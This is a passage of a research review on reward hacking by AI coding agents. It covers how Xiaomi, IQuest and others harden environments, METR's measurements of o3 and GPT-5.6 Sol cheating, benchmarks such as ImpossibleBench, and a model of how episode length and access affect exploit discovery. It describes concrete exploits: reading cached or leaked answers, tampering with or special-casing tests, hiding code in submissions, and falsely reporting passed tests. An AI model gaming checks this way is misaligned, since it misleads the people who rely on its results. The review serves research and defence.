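Next, a separate "hack agent" attacked the cleaned environments. The team gave it examples of earlier exploits, such as recovering a solution from a cache, and it also found many that the team had not seen in training. After each round, the team tightened the clean-up and ran the agent again, which tended to expose more weaknesses. The process stopped when the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment, though a more capable agent might still find one.

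The policy keeps changing and may find an exploit the hack agent missed, so the team also audits trajectories during training. On many coding tasks, a grading model compares all the attempts in a group. If it confirms that a passing attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero before the advantages are computed.

The correction has a large effect on the training signal. Xiaomi uses groups of 16 and does not divide by the standard deviation at this stage. Suppose four attempts pass honestly and one passes with a copied fix. Without the correction, the copied fix has an advantage of 1 − 5/16, or about +0.69. With it, the group mean falls to 4/16 and the copied fix has an advantage of −0.25, so training discourages it. If the copied fix is the only pass, the correction makes every reward zero and the group provides no training signal.

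Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout the final runs of both models. Access control alone can't be credited for this, because the runs also used the zeroed rewards, and before reinforcement learning the team had trained the models on examples in which the model notices its own attempt to cheat and corrects it. The report does not separate these effects. The count also excludes any hacks that the grading model did not confirm.

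*IQuest-Q1* (2026), an account of training another command-line agent, describes a narrower restriction. In some environments, the software checks each command before it runs and blocks any that match known attempts to fetch solutions or hidden tests. The agent receives a message that the operation was blocked and can carry on. For Terminal-Bench, the team removes Git history from tasks that do not need it and checks commands in tasks that do. This preserves more of the agent's normal tools, but the rules are based on hacks the team has already seen, so a new method may get through.

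The IQuest team excludes confirmed hacks from training, whereas Xiaomi scores them as failures. Exclusion keeps training from reinforcing an exploit. Scoring it as a failure can also make the policy less likely to repeat it, provided that another attempt in the group passes without cheating.

### Do new exploits replace old ones?

Xiaomi's rounds of attack and repair suggest that fixing the known exploits often leaves others to be found. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* measures how effective such a process can be.

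This 2026 paper runs a loop in which one agent attacks a grader and another repairs it. On KernelBench, where models write code for graphics processors, the loop cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0% without lowering the pass rate of honest solutions. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of previously documented exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The loop probably worked better on KernelBench because its tasks all have much the same form, so one repair can protect many of them, while Terminal-Bench tasks need different graders.

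Defences built against a weaker attacker can also work against stronger ones. Repairs made against Gemini 3 Flash reduced the attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on KernelBench from 76% to 0%, and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to 0%. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 39% to 17%. Zeng and colleagues also repair the grader and then test it against stronger agents that were not used in the repairs. The agent models stay unchanged, so any improvement must come from the environment.

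Pressure to pass the tests can also produce behaviour that falls short of an outright exploit. When Xiaomi's team trained models without the grading model that compares attempts, the models increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation checks, added speculative code for compatibility and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Closing off files and networks would not prevent this, because the agent does it in the code it has to submit and needs neither a leaked answer nor access to the grader.

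Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits. The evidence so far is mixed. Some agents go back to honest work when a shortcut disappears, as o3 did with the log, while others look for another shortcut, as Poolside's agents did when they turned from the Git history to the network.

### The cost in realism

Programmers can usually read their project's tests, so an agent that sees none works under unusual conditions. Desai and colleagues point out that if all tests are hidden on a long task, the instructions must spell out details that an engineer would normally learn from feedback. Most SWE-Marathon tasks therefore give the agent some visible tests and keep stricter ones for the final score. The agent still gets useful feedback, but it can also special-case the visible tests.

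Restricting permissions can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, accepts that cheating is easier for an agent with administrator rights but prefers to grant unrestricted access so that the agent does not waste time on permissions. To limit cheating, he recommends keeping reference answers out of the container, copying the tests in just before they run, and testing new features against a clean copy of any code supplied with the task. He also recommends running a version that asks agents to cheat, to see which tasks fail this check.

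These measures barely affect honest work, but a grader that runs in the agent's container still depends on whatever the agent changed there. Grading the finished work in a clean environment avoids this, but that is difficult when the task is to configure the machine itself.

A stricter grader can sometimes let designers give an agent more access. Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks ask the agent to write an input that triggers a particular bug. Large C and C++ projects often have dozens of ways to crash, so a grader that accepted any crash would also reward inputs that trigger other bugs. Xiaomi's grader accepts a crash only if the type of fault and its location match the original bug report. The agent gets the full source code and a compiled program to experiment on, as a security researcher would, whereas the earlier benchmark CyberGym withholds the compiled program.

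### An honest way out

A designer can also leave an exploit in place and give the agent something else to do when a task looks impossible. Zhong and colleagues first tried this through instructions. On the contest problems with conflicting tests, their strictest prompt told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. GPT-5 cheated on 1% of the problems with this prompt, compared with 92% under a looser one. On the repository tasks, the same approach lowered the rate only from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

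In those runs, an agent told to stop had no real way to do so, because the scaffold required a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failed tests. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a short message asking for human help, which ended the episode at once. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repository tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Agents had the same access to the tests as before, so these models had been cheating partly because the set-up kept prompting them for a passing answer.

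The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An agent uses it only if it recognises that the task is faulty and prefers stopping to passing, and the experiment does not show which of these conditions the model failed to meet. Locking the test files was the more promising remedy for this model.

Zhong and colleagues report that offering the option to ask for help only slightly reduces performance on solvable tasks, and they recommend it where practical. To use it in training, the designer would also have to decide how much reward a request for help earns. If it earns zero, it scores no better than a failed attempt, and a working exploit still earns 1. If it always earns 0.2, an agent with a 13% chance of solving a hard task honestly would do better to ask for help every time. The reward would have to depend on whether the task was faulty, which the designer could know for deliberately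 altered tasks but often not for the rest.

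## Where reward hacking has been observed most

Most documented reward hacking by recent language models involves agents that write code. These agents may cheat more than models that answer in a single reply, or researchers may have looked harder at them. Distinguishing these explanations would require a study that gives the same model both agentic and single-reply tasks and applies one definition of cheating to both. Few studies do this. METR's 2025 figures for o3, for example, compare one group of agentic tasks with another.

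### o3 on two sets of agentic tasks

METR tested o3 on HCAST, a collection of general software tasks, and on RE-Bench, a collection of research-engineering tasks such as speeding up a training script. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task.

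Because o3 worked as an agent on both collections, tool access alone does not explain the gap. METR first suggests that the gap arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have put the idea of bypassing it into the model's context. METR adds that RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and that the two collections used different scaffolds. Its data do not separate these explanations.

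METR also searched for cheating differently on HCAST and RE-Bench. Many HCAST tasks have only two possible scores, so a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest pass. METR therefore had Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the HCAST transcripts and then checked by hand whatever it flagged. On RE-Bench, METR inspected runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it found cheating. The full reading turned up far more cases, many of them failed attempts to cheat.

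METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model and found five cases of cheating in total, of which the model reader caught four and the score check caught three. METR warns that its totals may be significant underestimates, and undercounting on HCAST would make the gap between RE-Bench and HCAST look larger than it is. But undercounting would explain the whole gap only if the model reader had missed about 98% of the cheating on HCAST.

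The measured rate of reward hacking also depends on how cheating is defined. On the Rust programming-contest task, o3 often assumed that the environment contained the answers and wrote code to read them, though there were none. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the habit could have come from training, but a stricter definition would lower the RE-Bench rate.

Instructions made little difference on the one RE-Bench task where METR tested them. METR ran o3 20 times with each of four additions to the prompt. Telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

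A small later replication ran o3 ten times on the task of speeding up a training script, and a model judge classified all ten runs as cheating. Telling o3 that it had to train its own model and could not copy the reference model did not change the result. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten. The replication supports METR's finding of a very high rate on this task, but it included no general software tasks, so it did not test the 43-fold difference.

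### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing long tasks

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to disrupt METR's main measurement, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) obtained three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
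|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the highest figure is far beyond anything METR tested. Transformer also notes that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The model therefore looks either unremarkable or far ahead of its rivals, depending on the scoring rule.

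METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold, but it did not report the rate. The rate can't be inferred from the spread in the table, because results on a few long tasks can change a time horizon a lot. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of its informative long tasks, which suggests that cheating was especially common on those tasks.

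In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to hide code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both exploits required an environment that ran the model's code. METR cautions that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect the cheating rate.

### Repositories against single files

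*ImpossibleBench* comes closer to a fair comparison, because it applies one definition of cheating to the same models on large and small coding tasks. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repository tasks and 2.9% of the contest problems (3 of 103).

The repository tasks and the contest problems differed in more than codebase size. On the repository tasks, GPT-5 had a shell, a text editor and other tools, and up to 50 turns. On the contest problems, Zhong and colleagues put the tests in the prompt and gave the model no tools. It could submit up to ten solutions and saw which tests each one failed, so the contest problems were not quite single-turn tasks.

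The instructions mattered as much as the setting. When the tests contradicted each other, loosening the strict prompt described earlier raised GPT-5's cheating from 1% to 92% on the contest problems, but only from 54% to 66% on the repository tasks. Under the looser prompt, GPT-5 therefore cheated more on the single-file contest problems, where it had no shell and could edit only its own code, not the tests.

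Some of that 92% might come from misread instructions, since the loosest prompt tells the model both to follow the specification and to "pass all tests", which it could take as permission to satisfy even a contradictory test. But the next prompt omits the request to pass all tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the problems. The strict prompt, which tells the model to stop at a flawed test, lowered o3's cheating rate only to 33%.

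The low rate on single files therefore depends on an instruction that GPT-5 follows almost perfectly there but often ignores in a repository. Zhong and colleagues do not establish why, but a contradiction may be easier to notice, and to recognise as a reason to stop, when the whole problem fits in the prompt.

On the repository tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more often when the unaltered task was easy. METR's suggestion that difficulty explains the cheating on RE-Bench would predict the opposite, but cheating requires different things on the two benchmarks. In *ImpossibleBench*, the submission still has to pass the other tests, so an agent that can't understand the codebase may be unable to cheat successfully.

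### Cheating in a single reply

Experiments with logic puzzles show how a policy can reward hack without tricking the grader, even when the grader runs a program. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites an earlier survey which argued that such graders would end reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models facts about a set of trains and asked for a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. The grader checks only whether the rule labels every listed train correctly, so a model can also pass by naming each eastbound train. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and changed nothing else, which makes a list of names fail but doesn't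 affect a real rule.

Each model gave one answer per puzzle and had no tools. These are the results on the 250 hardest puzzles.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 74% of these puzzles, close to GPT-5's rate on the altered repository tasks. GPT-5 took it on only four of the 1,000 puzzles. However, GPT-5 could often solve the puzzles honestly, while the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution, so the difference between its two rates does not show that tools made it cheat.

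GPT-4o solved almost none of the hard puzzles and never took a shortcut, so inability alone doesn't produce shortcuts. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the models trained without it took none. But OLMo 3 32B had this training and also took none, while its successor, which had more of it, took 13 across all the puzzles. The researchers also had to make assumptions about how OpenAI trained its models.

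Their training experiment is firmer evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with the original grader and one with a stricter grader that renames the trains. At around step 250, the model trained with the original grader began to earn more reward than it scored under the stricter one. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. The model trained with the stricter grader showed no gap. The result covers one kind of puzzle and one small model, but it shows that a model can learn to cheat a weak grader even when it has nothing to tamper with.

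Graders of maths answers have a similar problem. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), language models fine-tuned to judge whether an answer is correct did better than general-purpose models on a fixed set of answers, but the researchers detected reward hacking in some training runs that used them as graders. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from a wider set of studies that the outcome of training depends more on whether the policy can exploit a grader's errors than on how often the grader makes them.

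Single-turn cheating also occurs outside logic and maths. *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 collection by Taylor and colleagues, contains 1,073 tasks, of which only 100 involve coding. Each prompt describes the grading method, which is easy to exploit. One task asks for a thank-you note and awards points for words such as "grateful".

*It's Just a Small Weapon* tested OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on this collection and on *ImpossibleBench*. Before any further training, the model cheated often on the single-turn tasks but on only 3% of the impossible contest problems, where it had tools, which is the opposite of the supposed pattern. But the comparison is uneven because the single-turn prompts point out the exploit, while the coding prompt tells the model to stop if it finds a flawed test. A model that fills a note with "grateful" may also believe it is doing what the user asked.

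*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers a wider range of situations, with eight settings, five of which don't involve code. Two are single-turn multiple-choice tests. In one of these, the model is told in the prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. In a sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

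All the leading models tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Average cheating rates were highest on easy programming problems with one wrong test, the multiple-choice test with the favoured wrong answer, and the sales task. Coding agents do not stand out in this list. Hard programming problems were not among the top three, which fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that models cheat more when the underlying task is easy. However, the suite contains no long coding tasks, which might have produced even higher rates.

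*Countdown-Code* gives a model a small task and the kind of access a coding agent has. The model must combine some numbers to reach a target, and it receives one file for its answer and another that checks the answer. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the check. When the researchers trained eight models on these puzzles, only two learned to cheat.

They then gave the resistant models about 15,600 example solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then cheated on over 96% of the puzzles, while a Llama model of similar size stayed near zero. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), by a second group, used a set of examples in which 10% cheated and also found that reinforcement learning on the flawed reward quickly taught the model to exploit it. On the same task, cheating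 ranged from almost none to almost universal depending on the model and its earlier training.

### Why coding agents dominate the record

These results show that serious reward hacking can occur without an agent. They do not show that single-turn cheating is equally common in ordinary use, because most of the high rates come from tests that make cheating easy or honest success impossible. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, advises against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. It recommends that researchers report, among other things, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole. METR's two collections differ in whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code.

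Part of the imbalance comes from where researchers look. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that earlier public benchmarks for reward hacking concentrated on a narrow set of coding exploits. Developers' figures also focus on coding. Anthropic's rates on impossible tasks, given earlier, cover only coding, and its system card for Claude Opus 5 gives no rate for edited and deleted tests. None of these figures can show whether the newest models cheat more as coding agents than in a single reply.

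Cheating by a coding agent can also be easier to prove, because a deleted test or a command that opens an answer file leaves a record in a single trajectory. Cheating was harder to detect in a customer-service setting studied by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, where the model was supposed to give every customer a link for rating its performance. They could detect it only by comparing many conversations and checking whether the model left out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones.

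An agent's reasoning also helps in detecting exploits, but it is not essential. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich and colleagues asked a model judge to separate exploits from legitimate runs. The probability that the judge rated a random exploit as more suspicious than a random legitimate run was 0.97 with the agent's reasoning and 0.92 without it.

Cheating in agentic tasks can be harder to detect. The model monitors in *ImpossibleBench* missed much more of the cheating on repositories than on single files, so an audit that relied on them would understate the difference in cheating rates.

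Greater opportunity better explains some of the gap. A coding agent can use exploits that are unavailable in a single reply, such as extracting hidden files, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Opportunity also depends on how visible an exploit is. Roth and colleagues found that agents cheated less as the planted answer became harder to find. RE-Bench showed o3 the scoring function, and *School of Reward Hacks* puts the scoring method in the prompt. A single-turn task with an obvious exploit can therefore lead to more cheating than a long agentic task with a well-hidden one.

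Training probably contributes too. In Thaman's tool-use tasks, the cheating rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model with much more reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and cheating rose in all four. The average relative increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. They suggest cheating rose more in coding because developers train models in so many coding environments.

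The 301% increase is relative to the earlier rate, so it does not mean that the models ended up cheating more on code than elsewhere. One of the three settings in the coding group is a data-entry task that the earlier models struggled to carry out at all. Some of the increase may therefore come from the later models being able to finish the task, which they had to do in order to cheat.

Experiments that train models in hackable coding environments show the effect more directly. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models on a varied set of them, and the models also cheated in new environments with a different structure. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used some of the same environments to raise gpt-oss-20b's cheating on the impossible contest problems from 3% to 38%. The model's cheating on the single-turn *School of Reward Hacks* tasks was already frequent and rose only slightly.

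Versions of the model that had first learned a rule against gaming evaluations also went through the hackable training. All of that training was agentic, yet these versions learned to cheat on the contest problems even when they had no tools. On *School of Reward Hacks*, they still cheated only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. The cheating learned in agentic training seems to have carried over much more readily to other coding tasks than to written ones, so the kind of task may matter more here than whether the model has tools.

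## Separating the effect of length from the effect of access

Coding agents usually have both long episodes and broad access, so either could explain why they cheat. Access matters because an agent can't use an exploit it can't reach, however long it works. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests on their impossible repository tasks, cheating fell almost to zero under the same turn limit. The four defences in Thaman's benchmark also removed most exploits on tasks with honest solutions. Broad access can be enough even without much time, since agents in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* often opened the planted solutions early in their runs.

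The case for an effect of length starts with Thaman's harder variants, which left agents' access unchanged. Honest solutions to these variants took about twice as many tool calls, and all 13 models exploited them more often. Desai and colleagues give three reasons why very long tasks are hard to protect: agents have hours to inspect files and tests, the graders have more parts to attack, and an exploit takes much less effort than honest work. Only the first is strictly an effect of length, because a grader with more parts gives the agent more access, and the effort of honest work depends on the task's difficulty.

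### A simple model of discovery

To cheat, an agent needs an exploit within reach, has to find it, and has to choose to use it. The chance of cheating in an episode is therefore

P(cheat) = P(reachable) × P(found, if reachable) × P(chosen, if found)

Suppose an exploit is reachable and the agent has the same chance, d, of finding it at every step. The chance of missing it T times in a row is (1 − d)^T, so the chance of finding it within T steps is 1 − (1 − d)^T. The values of d below are invented to show how much the effect of length can vary.

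| Chance of discovery per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing to find) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 (well hidden) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.2 (almost in plain view) | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Extra steps make a large difference when an exploit is hard to find, little difference when it is easy to find, and none when it does not exist. Researchers would therefore reach different conclusions about the effect of length depending on which exploits they tested. Because the formula multiplies its terms, which factor matters more depends on where the agent starts and how far each factor changes.

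The table assumes the agent runs until it reaches the limit, but agents also stop when they finish the task. Suppose an agent has a chance h of completing the work honestly at each step. In a long enough episode, it finds the exploit before the honest solution with probability d/(d + h). With d = 0.001 and h = 0.01, this is about 9%, even under a limit of 1,000 steps. If honest completion becomes ten times less likely per step, the figure rises to 43% with the same exploit and the same limit. Raising a step limit is therefore a different experiment from giving the agent a longer or harder task.

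Short episodes protect a training run much less than a single test, because training gives a policy many more chances to discover an exploit. The reward-hacking runs in *It's Just a Small Weapon* had 50 updates, each with eight attempts at each of 40 tasks, or 16,000 episodes. If each episode had only ten steps and d were 0.001, the policy would find the exploit about 160 times. Some of those discoveries could earn reward and make the exploit more likely in later episodes.

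### Steps that depend on earlier steps

The formula assumes that an agent's chance of discovery at one step, d, does not depend on what happened before. This fails when some runs look for exploits and others never do. Suppose d is 0.2 in half of an agent's runs and 0 in the other half. The average is 0.1, so the formula predicts that nearly all runs will find the exploit within 100 steps, but at most half can. Adding steps would then seem to have no further effect, although it would still raise the chance of discovery in any run that was searching.

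A model's willingness to cheat can also change during a run. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal inside three language models that tracks how badly a task is going. They had each model write stories, none involving cheating, about everyday tasks going well or badly. They defined the signal, *task badness*, as the difference between the model's average internal activity on the two kinds of story.

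On *ImpossibleBench* tasks, this signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of Qwen3.6-27B's internal activity over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. But no particular level set off cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached the typical level of a cheating run at some point.

The researchers also gave the models a sentence stating how many times a fix had failed and how many seconds the tests took. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but showed no comparable rise with the number of seconds. They included the seconds to check whether the signal simply tracked larger numbers, so this comparison does not test the effect of time itself. The result suggests that a long episode could change behaviour by giving the agent more failures to respond to.

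To test whether the signal affects cheating, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added it to Qwen's internal activity or subtracted it while the model worked. On one impossible task, a moderate subtraction cut cheating from 97% to 39%. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible but kept submitting honest fixes for longer. On a second task, adding the signal raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Access and task stayed the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the model's choices. The evidence comes from one model and two tasks, and the changes to the signal were about ten times as large as its natural rise. A larger subtraction ended the cheating, but the model then often reported that failed tests had passed.

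The pattern also varies between models. On problems with honest solutions, gpt-oss-20b's task badness was high throughout its cheating runs and equally high in runs that failed honestly. In *CheatBench*, most of the Gemma runs that opened a competitor's work did so after at most one rejection, so a gradual build-up of failures cannot explain their cheating.

If the chance of cheating rises during a run, a step limit could prevent more cheating than the simple formula predicts. With a constant chance of 0.001 per step, cheating occurs in about 10% of 100-step runs, and halving the limit reduces this to 5%. If the chance climbs steadily from near zero to 0.002 over 100 steps, the 100-step rate is still about 10%, but halving the limit reduces it to 2.5%.

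### Changing the tools

Zhong and colleagues compared a minimal and a full scaffold on the impossible repository tasks, both limited to 50 turns. The minimal scaffold ran whatever shell commands the model wrote. The full one added a Python tool, a text editor and a tool for thinking. With the full scaffold, the models solved more of the original tasks and cheated more on the impossible ones.

This is evidence that tools can increase cheating when the turn limit stays the same. But both scaffolds had a shell, which already let the agent read and edit the tests, so the comparison shows the effect of more convenient tools rather than of access itself. Episodes can also differ in length under the same limit. An agent with a better editor might finish sooner, or get further into a task before it has to decide whether to cheat.

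On the single-file contest problems, most models cheated more with the full scaffold than with the minimal one, with o3 the main exception. The minimal scaffold gave the model ten turns and no tools, while the full scaffold allowed 25 turns, provided tools, and put the solution and the tests in files. The increase could therefore come from the extra turns, the tools, or the chance to edit the tests.

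Most models cheated more on the contest problems with the full scaffold, even when it made them worse at the original problems, so greater ability does not explain the whole increase. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models trained mostly with tools and were therefore more inclined to cheat when they had them. If so, a scaffold can affect cheating by resembling the training environment, as well as by giving the agent more to exploit.

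*It's Just a Small Weapon* tests part of this idea by taking the tools away after training. The models trained in the hackable coding environments described earlier, which allowed up to 32 tool calls per episode. The researchers then tested them on the altered contest problems, once with tools and once with only the prompt and repeated submissions. Before this training, none of the models cheated often without tools. Afterwards, both models that had first learned a rule against gaming evaluations cheated both with and without tools.

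The models had therefore learned something more general than how to operate a particular tool. Without a shell they could not edit the tests, but they could still see them and special-case the answers. The experiment does not show whether the models needed tools to learn to cheat, because no matching group trained without them. It also uses one small model. Before the training, the two character-trained models gave usable answers on only about 81% of the problems without tools, which makes their starting rates less certain.

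Roth and colleagues compared two kinds of access in their text games, keeping the number of games the same. Each model played eight two-player games in sets of three. One planted file revealed the opponent's instructions, and another let the agent insert text into what the opponent saw. On average across 12 models, agents read the instructions in 17.5% of sets but inserted text in only 3.8%. The gap was widest for GLM-5.1, at 60% and 5.7%. Agents may have found inserting text less useful, harder to understand or less acceptable.

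Research on access predates language-model agents. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks on several tasks, including controlling simulated cars. In one experiment, they rounded the controller's accelerations to coarser or finer steps while keeping the network the same size. Finer steps lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. They made an existing action more precise without adding a tool or lengthening the episode.

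In a simulated epidemic, Pan and colleagues also gave a policy more accurate information by increasing the rate of random testing. Its proxy reward again stayed about the same, and its true reward fell slightly. These experiments show that a policy's actions and observations can affect reward hacking independently of its network's size. They provide little evidence about how much shell access affects reward hacking in a modern coding agent, because the networks learned each task from scratch and the researchers varied the length of training but not the length of an episode.

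### Changing the number of steps

Many experiments change only the number of steps to measure ordinary performance, but few do so to measure cheating. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) limited agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 runs of their code per problem, or set no limit, and kept the tasks, hidden submissions and scoring the same. In both languages tested, Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Claude Opus 4.6 solved many more problems as the limit rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom at every limit and solved only four problems in each language with no limit.

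The discovery model predicts the same pattern for exploits. More attempts help an agent that has some chance of success on each one, but barely help if that chance is close to zero. The researchers counted solutions, not cheating, but the same design would work with a planted exploit. However, each run of the code also gives the agent feedback, so limiting runs restricts information as well as length.

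Step limits can also appear to have an effect when they don't. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested two models on 30 problems with limits of 25, 50 and 150 steps, three times each. One model, nemotron-3-ultra, solved 21 problems in its first run at the standard 50-step limit and 27 in both repeats. Based on a single run, changing the limit would have seemed to improve performance, when most of the difference was random variation. A step limit cut short 59 of the model's 71 failed runs. In a study of cheating, such runs would count as honest even if the agent was about to use an exploit.

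Designers can also give an agent more chances at each turn instead of more turns. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies a method in which a model proposes several next actions and a selector model picks one. A judge examined 2,300 passing attempts and found reward hacking in 17. The rate was 0.7% with the extra proposals and 0.9% without them, although it should have risen if more proposals simply meant more chances to find an exploit.

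The selector may explain why it did not, because an exploit never runs if the selector rejects it. In one run, however, the selector kept picking actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. The study counted only passing attempts, so it does not show whether the extra proposals led to more failed attempts to cheat.

On the *ImpossibleBench* repository tasks, hiding the tests reduced cheating far more than limiting agents to one submission did. The two changes differ in strength, so this result doesn't establish that access matters more than episode length. Hiding the tests removes nearly every useful exploit, whereas an agent limited to one submission can still take many steps before it submits.

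### Impossible tasks and costly tasks

Task difficulty complicates every comparison of episode length, and the evidence on how it affects cheating seems contradictory. Zhong and colleagues found that the easier a repository task was in its original form, the more often models cheated on the impossible version. Thaman found more cheating on harder tasks, as did Roth and colleagues. These results can all be right, because making a task harder changes different things in different experiments.

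| Type of task | Honest success as difficulty rises | Work needed to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible (*ImpossibleBench*) | Stays at zero | Rises, because the submission still has to pass the other tests |
| Costly (Thaman's harder variants) | Takes more work | Stays about the same |

When a task is laborious but possible, a short exploit becomes more attractive as the honest solution gets longer. Making an honest solution easier to find doesn't help an agent on an impossible task, because that solution fails.

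The cheating rate measured in *ImpossibleBench* depends on both how often an agent tries to cheat and how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent tries to cheat on 60% of easy tasks and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, but tries on every hard task and succeeds in 40%. The measured rate would be 54% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. Cheating would appear to fall with difficulty even though the agent tried it more often.

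*Countdown-Code* measures cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests, so a weak model doesn't look honest just because it fails. This correction does not work for *ImpossibleBench*, because every passing solution there is cheating by definition and the corrected rate would always be 100%. Only a record of failed attempts could show whether models are less willing to cheat on the harder tasks or just less successful.

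Some long tasks may discourage cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, describes early trials with an open-ended research project. The researchers concluded that agents were less likely to cheat because they could keep making small, legitimate changes indefinitely. They used smaller projects for their main experiments. The evidence is weak because they did not repeat the early trials across many agents or runs, but it fits the idea that an agent turns to exploits when it runs out of promising honest work.

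Telling an agent that the stakes are high does not have the same effect as making its task harder. Roth and colleagues told some agents only to win, told others they would be rewarded or punished, and told others they would be replaced if they lost. These messages made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under more pressure. If failures encourage cheating, the agent may have to experience them in the task.

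Training favours exploits on hard tasks for a different reason: the exploits compete with fewer honest successes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* supports this by comparing models trained on easier and harder sets of problems. Those trained on the easier set began to reward hack about 70 updates later. When the researchers doubled training on the easier set from 400 to 800 updates, the rate of reward hacking on the test problems changed little, so the easier set seems to have done more than delay the hacking.

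### An experiment that crosses length with access

A better experiment would test every combination of several episode lengths and several levels of access to an exploit. Researchers could give agents the same tasks with limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. At each limit, some agents would have no exploit available, some would have one in plain view, and others would have one that takes effort to find. All would have the same shell, so that differences in tool access could not be mistaken for differences in access to an exploit. A separate comparison could remove the shell.

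The combinations matter because the main explanations predict different results.

| Exploit | Prediction if length only gives time to search | Prediction if failures also make agents more willing to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| None within reach | No successes at any length | No successes, but more attempts in longer episodes |
| In plain view | Similar cheating at most lengths | More cheating in longer episodes |
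| Well hidden | More cheating in longer episodes | More cheating in longer episodes, with a sharper rise after failures |

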